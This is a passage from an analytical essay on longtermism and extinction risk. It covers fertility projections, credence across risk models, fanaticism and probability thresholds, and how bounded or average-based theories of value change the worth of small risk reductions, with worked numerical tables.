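Even if humanity survives, its population might not be large. Thorstad points out that the usual estimates are of how many people a region could support, whereas demographers ask how many are likely to be born. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and now has about 2.3. In 2022, the figure was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and Brazil, and 1.1 in South Korea. Demographers mostly expect the world's population to peak by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then to decline.

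If fertility stays below replacement, the total number of future people is limited even without a catastrophe. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. If replacement is about two births, each generation is 0.83 times as large as the one before. A generation and all its descendants then total only about six times the size of that generation (1/(1 − 0.83)). Geruso and Spears project 20 to 30 billion future births, and about 30 billion if fertility settles at 1.8. MacAskill's illustration for an Earth-bound humanity has 50 million billion future people.

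On this projection, preventing extinction saves at most a few times as many people as are alive today, so encouraging larger families might matter more. Wars and famines would also matter more by comparison, since their effect on the number of future lives could be within a factor of ten or a hundred of extinction's, according to Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden.

Thorstad considers two ways the fertility decline might reverse. High-fertility groups could make up a growing share of the population, or technology could make it easier to raise children. He replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the most fertile groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline.

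These are good reasons to expect a smaller population over the next few centuries, but much weaker reasons to expect one over the next million years. Thorstad says high-fertility groups would take many centuries to become a large part of the population, but a million years is long enough for that to happen. Ord thinks the number of people the environment can support is probably a better guide than present trends extended for millions of years. He would add scenarios of permanent decline to the estimates, but he doesn't expect them to change the expected value much.

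Bentham's Bulldog notes that a 1% chance that people fill the available space lowers the expected population by only a factor of 100 compared with certainty. Someone who is 90% confident in 30 billion future lives and assigns the remaining 10% to Newberry's figure of 100 trillion should expect about ten trillion. The demographic evidence greatly changes which outcomes are likely, but it has much less effect on the expected value when most of that value comes from unlikely outcomes.

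Thorstad also tests a model in which technology makes expansion easy. Tarsney's comparison between public health and work on existential risk assumes that settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad instead supposes that colonists develop each planet for a thousand years before crowding drives them to the next star, five light-years away. This slows settlement to 0.5% of the speed of light, a twentieth of Tarsney's figure, so after any given time people have settled only one eight-thousandth as many stars.

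With slower settlement, work on existential risk now beats the health programme only if the yearly risk is below about one in 69,000, compared with Tarsney's one in 7,400. The threshold falls about ninefold, much less than the fall in the number of stars settled, because the value of settlement in this model depends on the fourth power of how long civilisation lasts. Slower settlement is therefore a serious problem if the yearly risk is near the old threshold, but doesn't matter if the risk is far below it.

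Digital populations might not follow human demographic patterns. Thorstad notes that people could program digital minds to value expansion, so they may be much more likely than humans to approach the largest population their resources allow.

### Where the probability goes

Grilo starts with the same kind of multiplication as Bostrom. He collected estimates of how much a dollar should reduce existential risk to be worth spending, and their median is 2.17 × 10^−13. Multiplying this by his estimate of 1.4 × 10^52 expected lives gives about 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. He thinks this is wrong because a world that narrowly escapes extinction need not have the average prospects of a surviving world. This objection does not depend on high risk later or on low fertility.

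In a discussion under the post, he gives an example with 101 possible futures, numbered from 0 to 100. Future i is worth 10^i − 1, so future 0, in which humanity dies out in 2025, is worth nothing. Future 1 is worth 9, future 2 is worth 99, and future 100 is worth almost 10^100. If an action changes the probability of future i by dpᵢ, the gain is

G = dp₀U₀ + dp₁U₁ + … + dp₁₀₀U₁₀₀

where Uᵢ is the value of future i and the changes in probability add up to zero. If all the probability that leaves future 0 goes to future 1, the gain is nine times the amount moved. It can never exceed 9, however valuable future 100 is and however likely it was to begin with.

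A critic in that discussion replied with the reasoning behind the proportional-gain formula. If U is the expected value of the future once humanity has survived the next year, lowering that year's risk by dp adds U × dp. As long as U stays the same, this gain is astronomical if U is astronomical and dp is not extremely small.

Both calculations are correct, and a smaller example shows how they differ. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction now (worth 0), a 40% chance of a short future (worth 9) and a 40% chance of a vast one (worth 999,999). The baseline is about 400,000. An action then halves the risk of immediate extinction:

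| Where the ten percentage points go | Extinction now | Short future | Vast future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to the short and vast futures | 10% | 45% | 45% | 50,000 |
| All to the short future | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.9 |

In the first row, humanity's chance of a vast future if it survives is 50%, the same as before the action. U is about 500,000, and the gain is a tenth of that. In the second row, the chance of a vast future given survival falls from 50% to 44%. Grilo's result therefore holds only if survivors have worse prospects on average after the action than before it.

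The chance of reaching a distant year is the chance of surviving 2025, times the chance of surviving 2026 given that humanity survived 2025, and so on. Raising the first factor raises the whole product unless later factors fall by enough to cancel the increase. When a critic pressed him, Grilo accepted that on his view, preventing extinction in 2025 makes extinction in 2026 more likely, even given that humanity survives 2025. The critic saw no reason to expect this, since people who became better at managing danger in 2025 would presumably not become worse at it in 2026.

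Grilo answered that he does not expect people to get worse at it. He thinks moving probability from extinction in 2025 to extinction in 2026 is much easier than moving it to an astronomically valuable world, and that the difficulty grows with the difference in value. He compares this with a pen that disappears from his desk while he is away for ten minutes. Something travelling at the speed of light could go 180 million kilometres in that time, but the pen is almost certainly still in his home.

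The analogy works for pens because they have to pass through nearby places to reach distant ones. But futures that differ enormously in value can differ in a single event. If an asteroid is due to hit the Earth in 2030 and people deflect it, they return to the future they would have had without it. Their recent escape doesn't put them in special danger in 2031.

Grilo illustrates his view by supposing that the extra probability shrinks exponentially with the value of the future, in proportion to e^(−v), where v is the number of lives. Taken literally, this would make it practically impossible to postpone extinction by even one year, because he counts one more year of the present world as about 80 million lives, and e^(−80,000,000) is effectively zero. A slower decline would avoid this result, but Grilo gives no evidence about how fast the decline should be.

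His argument from experience is stronger. He knows of no action whose measured benefits last more than a few centuries, and he takes this as strong evidence against permanent effects. The critic thought health programmes were a poor comparison, because humanity must survive next year to do anything afterwards. If humans had died out ten thousand years ago, nobody would be alive today, so whatever kept them alive has had an effect that has not faded. However, this does not help anyone identify such an action in advance.

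Grilo's result can also arise without the action making later years more dangerous. Suppose there is a 40% chance that humanity is careful, faces no danger now and has a vast future, and a 60% chance that it is careless, has a one-in-three chance of dying out now and has only a short future if it survives. These assumptions give the same starting probabilities as before (20%, 40% and 40%). Halving the present danger helps only if humanity is careless, so the ten percentage points taken from extinction all go to the short future, and the gain is 0.9.

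In this example, later risks cancel the benefit because the worlds that needed saving were also more vulnerable to those risks, so the cancellation doesn't require what the critic called a "weird conspiracy". This could easily be true to some extent, since a society that comes close to destroying itself may well come close again.

The gain equals the reduction in the probability of extinction multiplied by the average value of the worlds that the action rescues. It is therefore negligible only if those worlds have almost no chance of a vast future. If 1% of them reached one, the gain in the small example would be about 1,000. With 10^52 lives at stake, the gain would be enormous even if the chance were one in a trillion.

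### When averting extinction changes what follows

The answer depends mainly on whether a humanity that escapes the danger has the same prospects as one that never faced it. Another commenter on Grilo's post explored this with the example of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, who can get home only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. A castaway who survives the voyage can expect a normal lifespan, so making that week safer can add years to their life expectancy.

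In a variation, the castaway can wait two months for a ship that is certain to come, but the wait will cause lasting damage to their health. Suppose the raft offers a 50% chance of living another 60 years, and waiting guarantees 40 years. Waiting then raises life expectancy from 30 years to 40, a third of the gain from a safe voyage with no lasting harm. If the raft offered an 80% chance, waiting would lower life expectancy from 48 years to 40, even though it removes all the danger.

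Preventing extinction could have a similar drawback if, for example, it required a permanent surveillance state that suppressed later progress. In the three-outcome example, suppose an action halves the risk of immediate extinction but lowers a surviving humanity's chance of a vast future from 50% to 40%. The overall chance of a vast future then falls from 40% to 36%, and the expected value of the future falls by about 40,000.

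The action could also improve later prospects. If countries set up an institution to prevent one catastrophe and it then helped with others, the chance of a vast future given survival might rise from 50% to 60%. The gain would be about 140,000, almost three times the gain when later prospects stay the same.

The commenter also raised the possibility of futures worse than extinction. An action that prevents extinction without affecting anything else makes both good and terrible futures more likely, so its value depends on the balance between them.

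Reducing existential risk improves humanity's long-term prospects by definition, but Grilo argues that using the term to avoid these difficulties assumes what needs to be shown. Anyone who proposes a particular treaty or vaccine programme still has to give evidence that it has permanent effects. For the asteroid, the evidence is fairly direct, because astronomers can calculate its orbit and deflecting it need not change much else. Such evidence is harder to find for a society that has just avoided destroying itself with its own weapons, since both the weapons and the people who nearly used them remain.

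## What uncertainty about the size of the future does to the answer

Nobody knows whether the risk of extinction will fall or how much value will grow. Anyone judging an action therefore has to divide their credence, or degree of belief, among several models. The usual method is to calculate the action's gain under each model, multiply it by the credence in that model, and add the results.

Consider again the action that removes one ten-thousandth of a single year's risk. On Muñoz Morán's figures, it is worth 0.0001 years of the present world if risk and value stay constant, and 10,900 years if there is a time of perils and value grows with the cube of time. Suppose that somebody has 99% credence in the first model and 1% in the second. The expected gain is

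0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 10,900 ≈ 109 years

All but about a millionth of this total comes from the unlikely model. Someone certain of the likely model would have estimated the gain at 53 minutes.

The gain is still one part in 4.5 million of the baseline, because both models have the same risk in the first year. But the 1% credence raises the averaged baseline from 448 years to about 490 million years.

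The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, so a critic has to show that every high-stakes model deserves almost no credence. Making the low-stakes model more precise does not help. In the calculation above, if better evidence doubled the 53 minutes, the average would stay at 109 years, but if it cut the credence in the high-stakes model to 0.1%, the average would fall to 10.9 years. Chappell makes an exception when an equally credible scenario has equally high stakes in the opposite direction, because the two would cancel.

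### Finite gains can still dominate

Rethink Priorities suggests that such domination cannot happen. The gain is finite in all twenty of Muñoz Morán's scenarios, and the organisation infers that a scenario held with "minuscule credence" "won't overshadow the collective view". This does not follow. If one model made the gain infinite, any credence in it above zero would make the average infinite as well, and finite gains do prevent that. But a finite gain can still dominate if it is large enough for the credence attached to it:

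| Credence in the favourable model | Expected gain | Share of the gain from that model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 years | 99.9999% |
| 1 in a million | 4 days | 99% |
| 1 in 109 million | 1 hour 45 minutes | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 58 minutes | 10% |

Even at a credence of one in a million, the less likely model accounts for almost all of the average gain. The more likely model supplies most of the gain only if the credence in the less likely one is below about one in 109 million.

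Models with infinite totals are also easier to construct than the twenty scenarios suggest. Muñoz Morán's proof does not cover risks that fall to zero, and even a slow fall can make the total infinite. A reader of Chappell's post worked out that if the risk in the Nth century is about 1/N, humanity's chance of surviving N centuries is also about 1/N, and the expected value of the future is infinite. But the total grows extremely slowly. If the risk is a half in the first century, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, and each century has the same value, the expected value of the first billion years is only about 16 centuries' worth.

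Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, describes a worse difficulty. On some probability distributions over the total value of the future, expected value theory cannot compare any of the options people actually face, or even rank an option as equal to an identical one. Wilkinson calls this absurd and asks whether it can be avoided without giving up the impartial, additive ethics behind the case for longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most). A physical limit on how long life can last would avoid the problem only for someone certain that the limit exists.

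### When uncertainty about the risk matters

Being unsure how high the risk is often makes no difference. On the Simple Model, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v at every level of risk, so the average is also f × v. If value grows, or if the action removes a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is larger where the risk is lower. The table gives the gains for constant risks of 20% and 0.2% a century, and their averages for two ways of dividing credence between them:

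| Action and path of value | Risk 20% | Risk 0.2% | Equal credence | 1% credence in the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% of this century's risk, constant value | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Remove 10%, linear growth | 0.5v | 50v | 25v | 1v |
| Remove 10%, quadratic growth | 4.5v | 49,950v | 24,977v | 504v |
| Remove 0.1 percentage points, constant value | 0.005v | 0.5v | 0.25v | 0.01v |

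With linear growth and equal credence in the two risks, 99% of the expected gain comes from the low-risk world. Applying the formula to the average of the two risks would give about 1v, a twenty-fifth of the correct figure. Compared with certainty in the higher risk, even a 1% credence in the lower risk doubles the expected gain under linear growth and multiplies it by more than a hundred under quadratic growth.

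Rendall notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the *Stern Review*'s extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect about 1,000 more years on Stern's figure and 10,000 on a figure ten times lower. If the two are equally credible, the expected lifespan is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year. The midpoint of the two risk estimates, 0.055%, is about three times as high. The value of reducing this year's risk by a given absolute amount is roughly proportional to the expected lifespan, so Ng's estimate contributes far more to the average value than Stern's.

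Survival would also be evidence for the lower estimate of the risk. If humanity were still alive in 5,000 years, someone who began with equal credence in the two estimates should then be about 99% confident in the lower one. The risk they expect therefore falls over time, even though the risk is constant under each estimate.

### Whether near-certain extinction is overconfident

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, humanity has practically no chance of lasting a billion years. Beckstead, whom Rendall quotes, considers it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to surviving that long, because so much is uncertain, including how people will prepare for the dangers. His argument is compatible with thinking that a constant high risk is by far the most likely model, but not with being certain of it. Someone with 99% credence in that model could still think humanity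 has nearly a 1% chance of lasting a billion years.

But the effect on the gain depends on where the rest of the credence goes. Suppose that somebody gives 90% of their credence to a constant risk of 20% a century, with constant value, and consider two ways of assigning the other 10%:

- They might give it to a constant risk of one in a hundred million a century. Humanity then has about a 9% chance overall of lasting a billion years. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v on both models, so it is worth 0.1v on average.
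- They might give it to a risk of 20% this century and one in a hundred million in every later century. The overall chance of lasting a billion years is about 7%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 2 million v on this model, and 200,000v on average.

Both views are consistent with Beckstead's argument, but the same action is worth two million times as much on the second. On the first view, civilisations with long futures were in little danger anyway, so the action barely helps them. Beckstead's argument therefore supports a large baseline value for the future, but a large gain from the action also requires some credence in worlds that are dangerous now and safe later.

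*Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad's reply to Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog, concentrates on that combination. According to Thorstad, very high estimates often assume that the risk is now 10% to 20% a century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10^−15. Most of the countless strong claims about the far future must be very improbable, because they cannot all be true. He would happily give a probability below 10^−100 to one of his examples, a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols.

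He also warns that anybody can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, good or bad. If one person cites a small chance of lasting safety, another can reply that a dictator named Carol might torture all living beings for a very long time. He thinks the only way to settle such exchanges is to argue about which scenarios are more plausible.

In a comment under Thorstad's post, Chappell replies that people can reasonably disagree about what is implausible before considering any arguments, so Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default and put the burden of proof on everyone else. Chappell finds some of Thorstad's assumptions just as extreme, such as his apparent certainty that nobody will settle other star systems within two thousand years.

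The carols are a poor comparison for lasting safety because they are one peculiar story, whereas humanity might become safe through many different technologies and institutions, and the probabilities of these routes add up. The risk also doesn't have to fall as steeply as in Thorstad's list. Suppose it is 20% this century and 20% divided by N in the Nth century, which makes it 10% in the next century, 2% in the tenth and 0.2% in the hundredth. Humanity then has a 3.4% chance of lasting a billion years, and the expected value of those years is about 427,000v, even if every century is worth only v. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises that value by 2.5%, or about 10,700v. A credence of one in 100,000 in this gentle decline would therefore add about 0.1v to the expected gain, as much as the whole gain on the Simple Model.

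Someone would still have to argue that the risk is at all likely to decline in this way. Thorstad is right that uncertainty alone does not justify a figure of 1%, and the answer is proportional to whatever figure people choose.

He also complains that defenders of longtermism repeatedly rely on modest probabilities, first for a time of perils, then for a huge population, then for the moral theory that makes the population matter. Each step lowers the expected value by orders of magnitude, and he calls his strategy of pressing one doubt after another "shedding zeroes". In the mixture of the two models, the first 1% probability reduced the gain from 10,900 years to 109. A second, independent 1% would leave about 1.1 years, a third would leave 4 days, and a fourth would leave 57 minutes, roughly what the likely model contributes. The same four reductions would still leave 10^40 of the 10^48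 expected lives that Bentham's Bulldog starts from, which is why the size of the largest credible future matters so much in this dispute.

### Whether to act on unlikely scenarios

Someone who accepts the 1% may still hesitate to act on a figure that comes almost entirely from a scenario they believe to be false. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if it ranks a gamble with any chance of success, however small, above any certain good if the prize is large enough. Expected value theory is fanatical unless there is an upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be. According to the forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most compelling objections to longtermism.

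In another paper, *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments uses a chain of gambles. For illustration, suppose someone exchanges a certain gain for a 99% chance of a gain ten times as large, which seems to be an improvement. They then repeat the exchange, each time multiplying the chance of winning by 0.99 and the prize by ten. After 4,600 exchanges, the chance of winning anything is less than one in 10^20. If every exchange was an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, then the last gamble is better than the certain gain.

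To avoid this conclusion, one must deny that "better than" is transitive, or hold that at some step in the chain no prize, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance of winning. Wilkinson finds either option harder to accept than fanaticism. On his view, the 109 years are a good reason to act, and would still be one if the credence were one in a billion instead of 1%, provided the gain were correspondingly larger.

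Bradley Monton takes the opposite side in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He points out that people who maximise expected value can end up giving away everything they own for a minute chance of an immense reward. He proposes that they treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Thorstad reports that Monton's threshold is 5 × 10^−16, or one in two quadrillion, and that the mathematicians Condorcet and Borel recommended thresholds of around 10^−5 and 10^−6. (Thorstad calls Monton's paper a defence of fanaticism, which must be a slip.)

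A threshold is the kind of abrupt step that Wilkinson's chain makes hard to defend. Whether a possibility falls below the threshold can also depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A scenario with a probability of 1% is far above all three thresholds. But if someone splits it into a quadrillion equally likely variants that differ in details such as the date humanity becomes safe, each variant has a probability of 10^−17 and falls below Monton's threshold. A workable rule has to group similar possibilities together, and it is not obvious how similar they must be.

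With any sensible grouping, none of the three thresholds removes the favourable scenario from the 1% mixture.

### Low credence and small changes in risk

The 1% is not the only small probability in that mixture. Even if the favourable scenario is true, the action prevents extinction in only about two cases in ten million, because it removes so little of the first year's risk. The three thresholds treat these probabilities differently:

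| Probability | Size | Condorcet (10^−5) | Borel (10^−6) | Monton (5 × 10^−16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favourable scenario is true | 10^−2 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The action prevents extinction, if the scenario is true | 2.2 × 10^−7 | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Both | 2.2 × 10^−9 | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

Monton's threshold can also fall between the rows for a smaller action. Tarsney's cautious estimate is that a million dollars would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10^−14, forty times Monton's threshold. Multiplying this by a credence of 1% gives 2 × 10^−16, less than half the threshold.

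So it matters which probability the rule is about. One version ignores *outcomes* that are very unlikely whichever option people choose. In the favourable scenario, the average unit of value arrives about 40,000 years from now. Someone with a 1% credence in that scenario should think there is about a 0.015% chance that it is true and humanity survives that long. That chance exceeds even Condorcet's threshold, with or without the action. This version therefore keeps the vast future in the calculation for both options and counts in full the tiny difference the action makes to its probability.

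Under another version, we ignore the *situations in which the action would make a difference* if they are unlikely enough. With Condorcet's or Borel's threshold, this removes the whole gain, including the 53 minutes on the likely model, because the action is just as unlikely to prevent extinction on that model. This version is therefore an objection to small effects in general, and it would apply even if everyone knew exactly how large the future was.

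Borel's threshold of one in a million seems too strong, at least when applied to one person at a time. Greaves and MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, observe that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They also suggest 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound on the chance that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If a million people each gave a thousand dollars, each person's share of that chance would be one in a hundred billion. Under Borel's threshold, each donor should treat their own gift as useless, even though the gifts together have ten times the probability he requires. It seems more reasonable to judge the spending as a whole. Petra Kosonen likewise argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that longtermism can survive even if people discount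 small probabilities.

Thorstad thinks the helmet reply works only while the uncertainty is ordinary empirical uncertainty. Once people add their doubts about a time of perils, the present level of risk, and the right moral and decision theories, the probability of a best-case scenario can easily drop below even 5 × 10^−16. Starting from 1 in 100,000, these further doubts would have to lower the probability by a factor of 20 billion. That would take six independent claims with a credence of 1% each, since five would not quite be enough. With Borel's threshold, one such claim is enough.

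## Whether the size of the whole should affect how a gain is judged

Standard expected value theory ranks options by the differences between them, so value that is the same under every option doesn't affect the ranking. On this theory, someone who accepts the probabilities in these calculations would be mistaken to dismiss a gain because it is small relative to what the future is already worth.

### Value that exists either way

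Suppose one rescue is certain to save 10 lives and another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000, or 20 in expectation. Astronomers then discover that 10^16 people live in a distant galaxy, where neither rescue can affect them. If we count them, the options are worth 10^16 + 10 and 10^16 + 20 lives. The second option used to be worth twice as much as the first, and now it is worth only one part in 10^15 more. But it still saves ten more lives in expectation, so anyone who preferred it before has the same reason to prefer it now.

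For any set of options, adding a constant K to the value of every outcome adds K to the expected value of every option, because each option's probabilities sum to one.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish three scenarios for an action that reduces risk: the catastrophe happens despite the action, the action prevents it, or it would not have happened anyway. Apart from its cost, the action makes a difference only in the second scenario. When an action lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, as in the report's first example, the gain of 0.1 units comes from the one case in 100 in which it prevents extinction. The baseline of 8 units comes from the 80 cases in which humanity would have survived without the action. A small G/B therefore means only that these cases are far more common than those in which the action prevents extinction.

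The whole can be larger in two ways, and neither makes the gain smaller. If the distant galaxy holds more people, G stays the same and G/B falls. If humanity's own future is larger, G rises and G/B stays the same.

Dividing gains by the baseline is harmless when everyone divides by the same positive number, because the shares then rank actions in the same order as the gains. It causes problems when people ignore every share below some cut-off, or average shares across models with different baselines. Suppose two models are equally likely, a small one in which the future is worth 10 units and a large one in which it is worth a million. Action A adds 10% only in the small model, and action B adds 1% only in the large one. A has the higher average share, 5% against 0.5%, but its expected gain is half a unit, while B's is 5,000 units.

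### Where the scale starts

A gain can be a percentage of the baseline only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit do not have one, so the ratio between two temperatures depends on the unit. 10°C and 20°C differ by a factor of two in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 68. Ratios between differences do not depend on the unit, so the step from 10°C to 30°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C on both scales.

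Utilities in standard expected utility theory work the same way. Theorists construct them from preferences among gambles, and multiplying all the values by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no choices. Such a scale, called an interval scale, fixes the ratios between differences but not between levels. Tarsney and Thomas use only an interval scale when they compare how much better some populations are than others.

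The table shows the reduction from 20% to 19% again. Extinction and survival are always ten units apart, but the zero is in a different place each time:

| Value of extinction | Value of survival | Baseline (B) | Gain (G) | G/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0.1 | 1.25% |
| 100 | 110 | 108 | 0.1 | 0.09% |
| −8 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | undefined |
| −10 | 0 | −2 | 0.1 | −5% |

Every row describes the same choice. The gain is always 1% of the difference in value between survival and extinction, because the action raises the probability of survival by one percentage point. The gain as a share of the baseline depends on how the outcomes are labelled.

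Setting the value of extinction at zero is a stipulation, though a reasonable one for many purposes. Total utilitarians have a natural zero for a single life, when it is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a future with nobody in it contains no well-being to add up. But they still have to decide whose well-being to count. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10^11 wild mammals are alive today, and most could outlive a pandemic that killed only humans. If these animals count, a future without people is not worth zero, and it may be worth less, since a great many wild animals die soon after birth. Including the value of everything that has already happened would also change the baseline.

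The percentage is especially misleading when good and bad futures nearly balance. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −99, so the baseline expected value is 0.5. An action that shifts about 0.05 percentage points of probability from the bad future to the good one adds 0.1. That is 20% of the baseline but only 0.05% of the 199-unit difference between the two outcomes. Someone who heard "20%" might think the action had gone a fifth of the way towards securing a good future. If the bad future were worth −100 instead, the baseline would be zero and the percentage would be undefined.

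The formula for the proportional gain, f × r/(1 − r), still works here if extinction is worth zero, but it can give the same result whether the action is good or bad. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20%, with the rest split evenly between futures worth +100 and −99. The baseline expected value is 0.4, and halving the extinction risk raises it to 0.45, a gain of 12.5%. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one would add 1.99, about 40 times as much. If the bad future is instead worth −101, the baseline is −0.4, and halving the extinction risk lowers it to −0.45. The formula still gives +12.5%, because the change and the baseline are both negative, even though the action has made the future worse in expectation.

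### If there is a limit to value

Some views do make the size of the whole relevant. One is that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, which also blocks the fanaticism of expected value theory. If the best possible outcome is worth M and the worst is worth m, then raising the chance of survival by dp adds at most

dp × (M − m)

however many people the future might hold.

Suppose, for illustration, that n centuries of the present world are worth

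V(n) = 1,000n/(1,000 + n)

On a scale where no future can be worth more than 1,000 units, the first century is worth almost exactly one unit, a thousand centuries are worth 500, and a million are worth 999. An action now might raise the chance of a future lasting ten million centuries by 10^−8, where the alternative is immediate extinction. If every century counted equally and there were no limit, the action would be worth a tenth of a century, or ten years. With the limit, it is worth 0.00001 units, or about nine hours of the present world. It would still be worth about nine hours if the future lasted 10^40 centuries.

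Such gains can be large even if there is a limit. If the limit were a trillion centuries instead of a thousand, the same change in probability could be worth up to 10,000 centuries. Someone who wants to dismiss a small reduction in risk therefore has to argue both that there is a limit and that it is fairly low.

If the limit applies to the value of the entire world, past and present, a large baseline does diminish the gain. On the curve above, ten extra centuries are worth 9.9 units if nothing of value exists already, but only about 0.08, or 120 times less, if the world already contains the equivalent of 10,000 centuries. But then the value of helping people today also depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived and on whether anyone inhabits other galaxies, which is hard to believe.

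Everything else people might do also loses value at almost the same rate. With no background, 10,000 extra centuries are worth about 910 times as much as one extra century, rather than the 10,000 times that simple addition would give. If the world already contains a million centuries' worth of value, they are worth about 9,900 times as much. A short stretch of the curve is nearly straight, so once the existing total is large enough, modest additions compare in almost the same way on the bounded view as on an unbounded one.

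### Averages and background populations

Something similar happens with many theories on which the value of a population is not a sum. On average utilitarianism, for example, a population's value is the average welfare of its members. Tarsney and Thomas consider ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise everyone's welfare to 2 or add some number of new people at 1.5. Adding people is better on total utilitarianism if we add enough of them, but it is never better on average utilitarianism, because the average would stay below 1.5.

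But this assumes that nobody else exists. Suppose there are also 10^14 others whose average welfare is zero and whom neither option affects, and that the number of new people is a trillion. Raising the existing people's welfare then increases the overall average by about 0.0001, while adding the new people increases it by about 0.0148. The second gain is 148 times as large as the first, close to the ratio of 150 under total utilitarianism.

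The two theories come together because the background hardly lets the denominator change. If N people have an average welfare of c, adding n people with an average of w raises the overall average by

n × (w − c)/(N + n)

When n is small compared with N, this is close to n × (w − c)/N, which grows in proportion to the number of people added. When n is much larger than N, it levels off at w − c.

Average utilitarianism therefore approaches critical-level utilitarianism, on which each extra life adds its welfare minus a fixed threshold, here the average welfare of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for "variable value" theories, on which extra lives add less and less value as the population grows. Theories that subtract a penalty for inequality approach other additive theories. Under modest conditions, these give a benefit to someone worse off at least as much weight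 as the same benefit to someone better off.

The actual background population may well be large. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. Including all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. If small animals count for less, in proportion to their lifespans and cortical neuron counts, the figure for mammals falls to about 10^13, still a thousand times the number of people alive now.

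To see how the background affects extinction risk, they suppose that ten billion people with an average welfare of 1 face a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future people from existing. The future people would have an average welfare of 2, and the background population has an average of zero. They then calculate how much welfare the present generation should be willing to give up for a small reduction in the risk. The last column applies their rates to a reduction of one in a billion:

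| Theory | Background population | Welfare worth giving up, per unit of probability | For a reduction of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 2 | 0.0000002% of present welfare |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^13 | 4,001 | 0.0004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^20 | 19.99 million | 2% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Any | 20 million | 2% |

With no background, the size of the future makes almost no difference, and a tiny reduction in risk is worth only a tiny sacrifice, as someone who dismisses small shares would want. But enlarging the background makes reducing the risk *more* important relative to present welfare. With a background of 10^20, preventing the catastrophe raises the overall average by only 0.002, while raising everyone's present welfare by a whole unit raises it by 10^−10.

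Even with no background population, average utilitarianism can require extreme sacrifices when the choice is between certain catastrophe and certain survival. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) consider a present generation whose average welfare would be 1.5 if the catastrophe happened. They find that, if the future people exist, each present person could be about five million units worse off before the catastrophe became the better outcome. This is because ten billion people in agony barely lower the average once 10^17 other people exist. The result should alarm anyone who favors averages as a way to protect present people from having to sacrifice for a vast future, since the present people here are a negligible share of the whole.

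The convergence result requires a large enough background, and how large depends on the options. In the example, average utilitarianism closely matches the additive theory only when the background is much larger than the future at stake. Past animals can outnumber a future of 10^17 people, but they are far fewer than Bostrom's 10^52 simulated lives. A background larger than that would need many other civilisations. Tarsney and Thomas point out that the universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part humans could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, most are beyond our influence. But they call the existence of such civilisations entirely speculative.

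The average welfare of the background matters as much as its size. The average is probably near zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if the background consists mostly of short-lived animals, but nobody knows what it is if the background consists mostly of advanced civilisations. If the average were 3 instead of zero, the 20 million in the table would become minus 10 million, because adding people with a welfare of 2 would lower the average. Average utilitarians would then have reason to welcome the catastrophe.

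Not every theory converges with an additive one. Some egalitarian theories rank people from worst off to best off and give each person's welfare less weight than that of the person below. If the weights shrink by a constant proportion at each step, such a theory gives almost absolute priority to the worse off when the background population is large. Adding one excellent life can then make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas regard this as a serious objection to the theory.

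An average utilitarian could ignore the background population by averaging only over people whom present choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this makes people with the same values work against each other. In their example, Ann first chooses whether a person with welfare 0 lives now or a person with welfare −1 lives later. Ben then chooses whether to add three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. (The paper calls them A and B.)

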